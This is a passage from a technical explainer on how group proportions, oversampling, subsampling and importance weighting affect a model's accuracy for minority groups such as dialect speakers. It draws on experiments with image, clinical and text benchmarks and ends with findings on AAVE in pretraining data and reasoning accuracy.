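Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, each with two groups. They kept the training set size fixed, varied the first group's share from 0% to 100%, and measured each group's loss on separate test data, averaging over ten trials. The datasets had enough examples to fill the training set at every share without repeating any.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | First group's prevalence | Training examples | Fitted p (first group, second group) |
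|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the subject of a photograph travels by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10% | 10,000 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 or over, younger patients | 43% | 4,092 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Goodreads | A reviewer's rating of a book | History, fantasy | 38% | 50,000 | 0.074, 0.020 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns a certificate | At most secondary education, more education | 16% | 3,897 | 0.14, 0.068 |
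| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women, men | 50% | 10,771 | 0.018, 0.21 |

Overall loss hardly changed across a wide range of mixes. For the photographs, it rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and for the skin lesions, only when older patients made up less than 20%. In the other three datasets, the mix affected overall loss even less. Individual groups' losses could vary considerably over the same range. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy might therefore see no reason to prefer one mix to another, even when the choice makes a large difference to a minority.

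The experiments also compared ordinary training with importance weighting and, for the two image datasets, with GroupDRO. Both methods helped most when one group had a very small share of the data, and they helped less as the allocation improved. GroupDRO reduced the groups' losses more than importance weighting did. Importance weighting had little effect on the Mooc and Adult models and made the Goodreads model worse. The composition of the data affected performance more consistently than the training method did.

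One reason is that heavily weighted examples give a noisy estimate of a group's average loss. In the first section's example of 950 standard and 50 dialect texts, giving the two groups equal total weight estimates the same average loss as training on 500 texts from each, but with about 5.3 times the variance if losses vary equally within each group. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that the least noisy weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of a group's loss. If the groups' losses vary equally, no weights are needed once the training set has the right share of texts from each group.

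The fitted exponents ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. All are below 1, so full balance should reduce overall accuracy somewhat, and the best temperatures for overall risk would be about 1.02 to 1.54. But the loss can be small. With a 10% minority and p = 0.2, balancing raises the σ part of overall risk by 7% and lowers the minority's σ term by 28%. The best mix improves on the proportional one by only 0.2%, which is consistent with the flat curves in the experiments.

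The individual exponents are less reliable than the general pattern. A σ term with an exponent of 0.02 is almost constant, so it is hard to separate from the floor δ when fitting the curve. For fantasy reviews, the estimated floor was close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.72. In the Mooc data, removing demographic information from the model's inputs changed the exponent for less educated students from 0.14 to 1.0. The formula for the best share also assumes that the groups have the same exponent, but their exponents differed. In that case, the best share depends on the size of the training set, so a mix that suits 5,000 examples may not suit 50,000.

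Planning a large data collection from a small pilot is therefore risky. Rolf and colleagues fitted the curves to 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each genre and calculated the mix that should give the lowest loss for the worse-off genre. They then trained on new sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. On average, the calculated mix did better for the worse-off genre than either proportional or balanced sampling, without raising overall loss. But the calculated mix varied widely depending on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten trials. When the researchers tried every share in steps of one percentage point, the best was 7%.

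Later work also found that accuracy changes little around the best mix, using a measure that should favour balance. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained models on 343 mixes of four subgroups for each of four datasets, three of images and one of text. Each subgroup combined a label with an attribute, and the score was the average of the subgroups' accuracies, which weights them equally. Many unbalanced mixes matched or beat the balanced one. In the paper's theoretical model, the balanced mix reached 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. Pan and colleagues also derived a formula for which subgroups to add next. It improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance did, but they tested this from three starting mixes where the theory predicted a large difference.

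### Where the trade-off comes from

A larger minority share can lower accuracy for the majority because the data budget is fixed, the model has limited capacity, or the groups need different answers to the same input. Adding new minority data without removing existing data eliminates only the first of these causes.

In the example with p = 0.5, balancing 1,000 texts meant giving up 400 standard ones. Suppose the developer instead keeps all 900 standard texts and collects 800 new dialect ones. The dialect's risk falls from 0.100 to 0.033, the standard variety's stays at 0.033, and overall risk falls from 0.040 to 0.033. The shared κ term also falls for both groups because there are more texts in total, so the only drawback is the cost of the new texts.

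In this model, more data can never hurt, since every term either falls or stays the same. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in their skin-lesion data. One study in the collection, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Adding these images lowered performance on the other studies' images from 0.905 to 0.890, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that SONIC's different rate of malignancy may partly explain the drop.

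Hospital records show the same problem. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care. For one hospital, a model trained on its own patients scored 0.842 on the same scale. Adding patients from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, while adding patients from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A follow-up by Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, measured accuracy for each ethnic group. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Across hospitals, raising a group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy for that group. Each test set had only 400 patients, so the figures for small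 groups are noisy. Still, a developer can't assume that all text in a dialect will help. Tweets, for instance, may be a poor substitute for the questions that its speakers ask a model.

### Limited capacity

When a model is too small to learn everything, training favours what is common. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified network with room for N features. They proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest product of frequency (the share of the data that uses the feature) and importance.

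Suppose that 95% of texts are standard and 5% are in a dialect, and that each variety has its own features, with importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If features are ranked by importance times the variety's share of the texts, a network with room for four features will use all four for the standard variety. The fourth standard feature scores 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059, while the dialect's most important feature scores 0.05. More data in the same proportions wouldn't change this. If the developer adds new dialect texts until the two varieties are equally common, the network will keep two features for each. The standard variety then loses its third and fourth features, even though all its texts are still in the data.

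Larger models reduce this conflict. With room for eight features, the network already learns the dialect's most important feature from the original mix, and balancing the data hurts performance on the standard variety about half as much as it did with four. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. When they inserted new tasks into the training data at controlled frequencies, only the larger models learned the rare, complex ones. In speech recognition, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that training on many languages and tasks made small models worse at English than English-only training with the same computing power, but made the largest models better.

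The simplified network probably exaggerates the problem for dialects, because its tasks share no features. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that the information a shared representation can provide about each of its tasks adds up to at most its capacity plus the redundancy between the tasks. A representation with a capacity of 10 bits can therefore provide an average of at most 5 bits about each of two unrelated tasks, or 7 bits if the tasks have 4 bits of redundancy. A dialect and its standard variety overlap heavily, so by analogy the dialect should need much less extra capacity than an unrelated language.

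Extra capacity doesn't always help a small group, though. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) shows that when a simple linear model has enough shared capacity to handle every task separately, training on one task stops improving the others, and the model may overfit a task with little data. According to *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), training one model on two groups can widen the gap in results between them, compared with training two separate models, even when the data are balanced. Whether it does depends partly on the model's size.

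### Different answers to the same input

Sometimes no single answer is right for both groups. To "table" a proposal usually means to postpone it in American English and to put it forward for discussion in British English. If 90% of users are American and 10% are British, a model that has to explain the phrase without any context is right for 90% of users when it answers "postpone". If oversampling gives British usage more than half of the total training weight, the model will switch to "put forward" and be right for only 10%.

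A larger model wouldn't solve this either. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) tested two mismatched tasks, one of which made the model worse at the other. The harm persisted when the researchers widened the network's hidden layer from 32 units to 2,048.

Chen and colleagues divide the gap in error between groups into variance, bias and noise, which helps predict what new data can do. Variance comes from having too few examples, and more data reduces it. Bias arises when the type of model can't fit both groups well. Noise is the error that would remain even for the best possible predictor, and only more information about each case can reduce it. When they predicted income from US census data, the model misclassified high earners as low earners more often if they were women. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 people to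 10,000. According to the fitted curves, a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

A language model often lacks information about which variety the user speaks. If the user has written "colour" and "organisation" earlier in the conversation, the model can infer that "table" probably has its British meaning. Such cues let it answer each group correctly, but it still needs enough British examples in training to learn the connection between spelling and meaning.

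## Why can oversampling or upweighting the same examples fail?

Giving 50 dialect texts more weight adds no new examples, and a large network may fit those 50 exactly without learning much that applies to other dialect text.

### The cost in precision

Statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. If losses have the same variance $s^2$ throughout, a weighted average has variance $s^2\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$, so

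$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

If 950 texts from one group each get a weight of 1/950 and 50 texts from the other each get 1/50, the weights sum to 2 and their squares sum to 1/950 + 1/50, or about 0.021. The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, 4/0.021, or about 190. The developer has 1,000 texts but can estimate the balanced loss only as precisely as with 95 texts from each group.

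Adding more standard text barely helps. When two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ have equal total weight, the effective sample size is $4/(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$, which is always less than four times the size of the smaller group. With 950 standard texts and 50 dialect texts, it is 190. Increasing the standard texts to a million would raise it to just under 200.

Milder corrections cost less. The table applies temperature sampling to the same 1,000 texts.

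| τ | Dialect share of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 19% | 718 |
| 3.33 | 29% | 447 |
| 5 | 36% | 335 |
| very large | 50% | 190 |

Oversampling has the same limit. Subsampling to 50 texts per group gives an even smaller effective sample size of 100. Yet in many experiments with neural networks, subsampling does as well as weighting or better, which variance alone can't explain.

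### How a network can ignore its weights

Example weights matter when a model can't fit every example. A straight line drawn through curved data has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. A large network can often fit every training example. When it does, it has no such tradeoff to make, and multiplying the loss on a dialect text by 19 has no effect because that loss is already zero.

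In classification the loss usually never reaches zero, but the weights can still lose their effect. Once the model classifies an example correctly, its loss falls roughly as $e^{-m}$, where the margin m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. A weight of 19 gives

$$19e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 2.94)}$$

so it has the same effect as making the margin 2.94 smaller. That is a large change when margins are around 3, early in training. But a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing all its margins, and by the time they reach 300, a change of 2.94 is only 1%.

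Byrd and Lipton observed this fading in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) there was no clear relationship. The researchers also took a majority vote of nine runs for each of 17 weightings. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test photograph's label, while runs with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time.

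They also removed some of the photographs of one class and weighted the loss to compensate, but the networks still favoured the larger class. Mislabelling 5% of the training photographs didn't restore the effect of the weights, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. The weights would still have had an effect at the end of an ordinary training run.

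Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained why the effect fades so slowly. They studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that the classifier can divide without error. Whatever the weights, training converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. After t steps, the distance between the current direction of the boundary and its final one is at most a constant times

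$$\frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^*\|w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and the middle term measures how far the weights are from $p^*$, which concentrates on the examples closest to the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so they can change how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Because the denominator grows with the logarithm of t, halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

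If the data aren't separable, the weights do affect the final solution. Xu and colleagues proved that each choice of weights then leads to its own best fit on the part of the data the classifier can't separate. In this classical case, errors are unavoidable and the weights determine where they fall.

### Early stopping and regularisation

A developer can preserve the effect of the weights by stopping training before it fades or by preventing the margins from growing indefinitely, which L2 regularisation does by penalising large parameters. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training and doesn't penalise the large parameters that large margins require.

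The drawback is that the effect of a weight of 19 then depends on the strength of the penalty and the number of epochs, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Idrissi and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks. When they considered only models trained with weak L2 regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points for oversampling by group, but by only 1.5 points for subsampling by group.

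They also point out that stopping early makes oversampling resemble subsampling. In 1,000 balanced draws from the 950 standard and 50 dialect texts, about 59% of the standard texts never appear, so a developer who stops there has in effect discarded them.

### Why discarding data can help

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that upweighting worked better in small networks than in large ones. The networks classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training set. With upweighting, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training photograph had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average accuracy was better. With subsampling, larger networks did better than smaller ones,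 and a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

Their explanation is that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires the least memorisation. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds in 1,000 photographs. In 900 of them, the background matches the bird, and in 20% of all the photographs, the bird's shape is too unclear to identify. A network that relies on the background has to memorise 100 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorise 200 unclear birds. Relying on the background therefore requires less memorisation, and giving the exceptions more weight doesn't change how many examples the network has to memorise. If the developer keeps only 100 of the matching photographs, a network that relies on the background still has to memorise 100 examples, but one that relies on shape has to memorise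 only 40.

This explanation applies only if the model can learn a shortcut that works for the majority and fails for the minority. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the shortcut from simulated data, or balanced the groups, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. A dialect may or may not involve such a shortcut. In abuse detection, for example, a model could rely on a word that is an insult in the standard variety but a friendly greeting in the dialect.

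*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on a shortcut. A maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest examples of two classes, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. Suppose each class follows a normal distribution along one dimension, and the training set has 950 examples of one class and 50 of the other. The most extreme of the 950 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations from its class's mean, and the most extreme of the 50 about 2.2. The boundary therefore moves about half a standard deviation towards the smaller class, which increases that class's errors. Discarding 900 examples from the larger class makes the two sides symmetrical.

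The benefit of subsampling depends on the tails of the distribution. If the examples are spread evenly over a fixed range, even 50 of them will include some near its edge, and Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that subsampling then brings no improvement. They found that the tails matter in the same way for imbalanced groups within balanced classes, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. The proofs concern linear classifiers on separable data, so they apply best to networks that have fitted all their training examples.

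### Results on two text datasets

Two of the standard benchmarks use text. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on the correct label and on whether the comment mentions an identity such as a gender or religion. In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the groups depend on the correct label and on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never". Negations usually signal a contradiction in this dataset, so the smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

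Idrissi and colleagues trained BERT on both. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

| Method | CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Oversampling by class | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Subsampling by class | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Oversampling by group | 72.0% | 69.6% |
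| Subsampling by group | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| GroupDRO | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Oversampling and subsampling by group differed by less than one point in performance, even though oversampling had two or three times the effective data. For CivilComments, balanced weights on all 269,038 comments give an effective sample size of about 105,000, compared with about 51,000 comments after subsampling. For MultiNLI, the figures are about 28,000 and 9,100. The small difference in performance suggests that variance wasn't the main limit on either dataset.

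Balancing also helped much less on MultiNLI than on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because few sentences contain a negation, so the negation shortcut is of limited use and removing it doesn't make up for the loss of data. GroupDRO did much better than balancing on MultiNLI.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that oversampling and upweighting can both fail when used to balance classes instead of groups. They used standard settings and trained without early stopping. On CivilComments, where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both methods and ended no higher than with ordinary training. They attribute this to overfitting on the smallest group within the smaller class, whose examples are repeated or weighted most heavily relative to their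 number.

Tuning explains much of the disagreement. Idrissi and colleagues trained for at most seven epochs on the text datasets and picked the best epoch, while LaBonte and colleagues trained for 20 and acknowledge that well-chosen early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. However, choosing the stopping point by worst-group accuracy requires a validation set with group labels, and for a small dialect, that set may be too small to identify the best epoch reliably.

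Subsampling by class can remove most of a group that is already small. In Waterbirds, an image benchmark like the example above, land birds outnumber water birds by 3.3 to one, but only 184 land birds appear over water. Cutting the land birds down to the number of water birds leaves about 56 of those 184, which lowers accuracy on that group. This doesn't explain why subsampling by class did poorly on CivilComments, because the larger class there has no small group. Of its 238,523 non-toxic comments, 90,337 mention an identity.

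LaBonte and colleagues propose combining the two methods by discarding part of the larger class, then oversampling the smaller one until the classes are balanced. On CivilComments, the best version reduced the ratio to three to one before oversampling and reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%. This keeps about 91,500 non-toxic comments, and each toxic comment appears three times as often as a non-toxic one, rather than eight. The combined method beat oversampling, upweighting and subsampling on CivilComments and Waterbirds, but subsampling remained best on the celebrity photographs.

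The researchers also tried sampling the whole dataset at a class ratio between the original and full balance, which did worse than the mixture. Temperature sampling also corrects imbalance only partially, so this result is some evidence against using it for classifiers, though only on benchmarks built around shortcuts.

### Later evidence

In the thesis *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025), one of LaBonte's co-authors, extended the experiments to balancing by group. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments also collapsed when oversampling or upweighting used the correct group labels. On MultiNLI, only upweighting caused a collapse. LaBonte and colleagues had found that BERT did not fit all of MultiNLI's training examples at any of the five sizes they tried, up to 109 million parameters. Heavy weights on a few examples can therefore harm a model even if it hasn't fit its whole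 training set.

The thesis also casts doubt on how much maximum-margin theory explains in practice. Zhang studied last-layer retraining, in which a developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except its final layer, and retrains that layer on examples held out from the original training. The final layer converged far too slowly to come close to the maximum-margin boundary during retraining, which suggests that the boundary doesn't explain the method's benefits. Accuracy on each group also correlated more strongly with the average margin over the training data than with the smallest margin, which the theory emphasises.

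The results better fit a simpler explanation, that retraining improved worst-group accuracy when the held-out examples contained a larger share of the minority groups. On CivilComments, its correlation with group balance was above 0.99. For a developer with little dialect data, this suggests keeping some of it out of the main training run and using it to adjust the final layer. But ordinary training with the best class-balancing method did as well as last-layer retraining, so the retraining stage may bring no benefit.

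### Sampling and weighting in small batches

Oversampling and upweighting have the same objective, but only upweighting collapsed on MultiNLI. The two methods can behave differently because their training steps are identical only when each step uses the whole dataset. With small random batches, the steps are the same only on average.

Li and colleagues proved that upweighting always makes these steps at least as variable as oversampling does, and that the difference grows with the temperature. They measure the variability of upweighting by

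$$\sum_g \frac{p_g^2}{\alpha_g}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of influence that the developer wants for group g and $\alpha_g$ is its share of the data. For equal influence in the example, this is 0.25/0.95 + 0.25/0.05 = 5.26, compared with 1 for oversampling. It is also the 1,000 texts divided by their effective sample size of 190. If texts from both groups push the model's parameters by similar amounts, a batch of 100 texts drawn at random and then weighted is about as informative as a balanced batch of 19.

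Oversampling avoids this noise within each step, but the dataset still has only 50 dialect texts, so the model learns from them faster and can overfit them sooner. Li and colleagues trained translation models on 40 million English–French sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. At every temperature they tried, oversampling reduced the loss faster than upweighting, and the difference was larger at higher temperatures. Given enough steps, the two methods reached the same loss on new text. But at temperatures of 3 and 5, oversampling made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. At a temperature of 5, oversampling draws each Romanian pair about 20 times in the number of draws that would cover the whole dataset once.

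The noisier steps may explain why upweighting did worse on MultiNLI, where balancing gives an example from the smallest group 44 times the weight of one from the largest. For a dialect, oversampling is usually the safer choice, as long as the developer checks the loss on held-out dialect text and reduces or stops the oversampling when that loss starts to rise.

### Errors can move between groups

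Even when weights have an effect, they may redistribute errors instead of reducing them. *Reweighting is not Harmless* shows this for Kamiran and Calders' weights, which equalise groups' rates of positive outcomes. The researchers simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people each, in which a 20% minority had a condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). A logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without weighting and 36.8% with it, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members.

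The model improved by a common measure of fairness because the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases narrowed, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The same pattern appeared in all six types of classifier tested, including a neural network. When the minority had the condition less often than the majority, the weights instead reduced the minority's rate of missed cases by 11.2 points.

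Inverse-proportion weights wouldn't cause this shift, because they give every member of a group the same weight, whether or not the person has the condition. A logistic regression that includes group membership therefore still predicts the correct average rate for each group. But the weights can still change each group's errors by changing what the model learns from features the groups share. A developer who weights a dialect more heavily should compare each group's errors before and after, with a separate rate for each type of error if the task has more than one.

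### What should differ for language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that saw the same examples many times. A language model sees most of its pretraining text about once, so it has little opportunity to memorise it. It also can't predict every word correctly, because many words could follow a phrase such as "she went to the". Its losses therefore stay well above zero, and it keeps trading off errors on the standard variety against errors on the dialect. By analogy with Xu and colleagues' result for data that a classifier can't separate, example weights should continue to matter throughout training.

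Scarce text is different because a strong correction makes the model see it repeatedly. Li and colleagues' language-modelling experiments used a web corpus with 2,733 billion tokens of English, 162 billion of Italian, 39 billion of Chinese and one billion of Swahili. If a developer trained on a trillion tokens of this corpus in proportion to size, the model would see about a third of the text in each language, once. At τ = 5, it would see about a sixth of the English and go through the Swahili 93 times. It would still see each English text at most once, but the Swahili would be in the same position as the small groups in the classifier experiments. Each repeat would also tend to teach the model less than the one before.

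Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often involves several passes through the data. This makes it closer to the classifier experiments for every group, so the BERT results are a better guide to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

In Li and colleagues' own, smaller training runs, repetition still helped a great deal. The loss on new Swahili text was 4.09 with proportional sampling and 3.12 at τ = 5, while the loss on English rose from 2.67 to 2.91. Among the sampling schedules, using τ = 5 for the first half of training and proportional sampling for the second gave the lowest Swahili loss, 2.94, even though the model saw less Swahili than with τ = 5 throughout. The English loss under this schedule was 2.75.

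## Which groups gain from more data of their own?

New examples from a group add information that repeated ones can't, but they don't always improve a model's performance for that group. In some experiments, a model was as accurate for a group after fine-tuning on none of that group's examples as after fine-tuning only on them. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed the latent separation hypothesis to explain this in *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (since retitled *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*). According to the hypothesis, a group gains from a larger share of the fine-tuning data to the degree that the pretrained model represents the group's examples differently from other examples with the same label.

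A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input before its final layer turns them into an answer. Suppose a model classifies comments as toxic or not. If toxic comments in a dialect and in the standard variety have similar representations, what the final layer learns from one will also work for the other. Adding a standard comment to the training data then helps dialect speakers about as much as adding a dialect comment. This case corresponds to a σ near zero in the scaling model of Rolf and colleagues. If the representations differ, the final layer needs examples of both.

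The comparison has to be within each label because the mix of labels can differ between groups. If 26% of one group's comments are toxic and 11% of the other's are, the two groups' representations will differ overall even if the model represents their toxic comments similarly.

### A limit on what the mix can change

Alloula and colleagues measure separation by total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q over a set of bins, it is

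$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b |P(b) - Q(b)|$$

Total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If toxic standard comments fall into three bins in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and toxic dialect comments in the proportions 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is 0.1. This is the largest difference between the two groups' chances of falling in any set of bins. With equal numbers of comments from each group, a classifier that uses only the bin can identify a comment's group with an accuracy of at most (1 + TV)/2, or 55% here.

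The final layer divides representations into a toxic side and a non-toxic side. If the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε for each label, the shares of each group's comments that fall on the correct side also differ by at most ε for that label. With ε = 0.05, a final layer that catches 80% of toxic comments in the standard dialect must catch between 75% and 85% of those in the minority dialect. Retraining the final layer on a different mix of data can move the boundary, but the shares will still differ by at most ε.

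Alloula and colleagues use this to compare two final layers trained on different mixes. For any group a, they prove that

$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a - \mathrm{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\mathrm{Acc}' - \mathrm{Acc}''|$$

where Acc is the average of the accuracies on the two labels. In words, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes overall accuracy.

The guarantee is weakest for small groups. The proof implies that the bound of 2ε can be tightened to 2(1 − π)ε for a group that makes up a share π of the test examples with each label. With ε = 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, the accuracy of a 5% minority could change by up to 9.5 points, and that of the other 95% by up to 0.5.

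### What happened when the mix changed

The experiments used four datasets: coloured digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments from CivilComments. For each dataset, the researchers trained a model on a random part of the data, then fine-tuned it on 11 mixes of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A group could be either side of a two-way split, such as X-rays taken from the front, so many of the groups weren't groups of users.

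In a test case with a predictable result, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and each digit was red or green. Its representations separated low digits from high ones about twice as strongly as red from green. Accuracy on high digits fell sharply when the researchers reduced their share of the fine-tuning data, but accuracy on red digits stayed about the same even when the data contained none. All these groups had the same size, initial accuracy and share of even digits, so none of these factors could have predicted the difference.

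The table gives results for some splits in the other datasets. Each figure is the change in a group's accuracy, in percentage points, as its share of the data rises from 0% to 100%. The change is estimated by fitting a straight line and averaged over the two groups.

| Dataset | Split | Fine-tuning the whole network | Fine-tuning the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photograph | 12.9 | 2.0 |
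| Skin lesions | Patient's sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Mention of race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Comments | Before or after 2017 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Angle of the X-ray | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Patient's sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Patient's race | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Random splits, which should show no effect, gave figures of up to 1.0 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, so effects of that size may be noise. The theorem is about retraining the final layer, where no effect exceeded 2.0 points. The mix mattered more when the researchers changed more of the network, and most when they trained it from scratch.

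A group's share of the original training data didn't significantly predict its gain in any of the three real datasets. This is a problem for inverse-proportion weights, which depend only on size. Groups with lower initial accuracy gained significantly more in the chest X-rays (a correlation of 0.52) and the comments (0.93), but not in the skin lesions. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests with its description of the usual explanations as unreliable.

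Separation correlated significantly with the gain in all three datasets. But each correlation is based on only five to eleven splits, and other differences between the groups may contribute to it. For example, 26% of comments that mention sexual orientation are toxic, compared with 11% of the rest. Changing the share of comments that mention sexual orientation also changes the share of toxic comments, which the theorem assumes is fixed.

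The researchers also tested whether separation causes the effect. While training a chest X-ray model, they added a penalty for representing the groups differently. Separation fell by 13%, and group accuracy no longer depended on the mix. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty probably removed information that the model needed for diagnosis.

### A test with radiology models

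A developer could use the hypothesis to decide which data to collect before fine-tuning an existing model. Alloula and colleagues tried this with CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two radiology models trained on more than a million images each. In both models, groups defined by how the X-ray was taken were the most separated, followed by groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The hypothesis so predicted that balancing the angle of the X-rays would help more than balancing patients' sex or race.

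The prediction was correct. For groups defined by imaging, training on an even mix rather than on one group alone raised average group accuracy by more than two points in CheXagent and more than three in RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing by sex or race had little effect. Across all the splits, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to the mix ranged from 0.60 to 0.95, depending on the model and the measure of distance.

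Most developers already have some data from each group, so they should expect a smaller benefit from adding more than a comparison with no data would show. A dialect with very little data may be an exception, because in the earlier experiments the loss changed about twice as fast at the ends of the range (0% to 10% and 90% to 100%) as over the whole range.

### Where dialect gaps arise

Developers often filter out dialect text before training, which is one reason AAVE is scarce in pretraining data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for AAVE in 12 open collections of pretraining text. It identified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAVE in most collections, and only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational text. The widely used C4 collection excludes pages containing words on a block list, which by their counts removes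 37% of the documents classified as AAVE but less than 8% of all documents. Most of the 16 automated filters they tested were also more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAVE.

Yang looked for differences at later stages, using a corrected version of ReDial with 1,200 paired problems. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | SAE | AAVE | Gap in points |
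|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

For GPT-5.5, the AAVE wording raised the error rate from 8.9% to 12.0%, so it made about a third more errors.

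One possible cause of the accuracy gap is the tokenizer, which splits AAVE into slightly more pieces per word than SAE. To test this, Yang made nine smaller models process the problems one character at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way a tokenizer splits the question therefore doesn't explain the gap, but tokenization could still have affected what the models learned, since their developers had trained them with the usual tokenizers.

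Yang also trained a simple classifier to identify each question's variety from the model's hidden state (its internal representation) when it answers. The classifier was right 99.0% to 100% of the time with ordinary tokens and 86.4% to 99.6% of the time with single characters.

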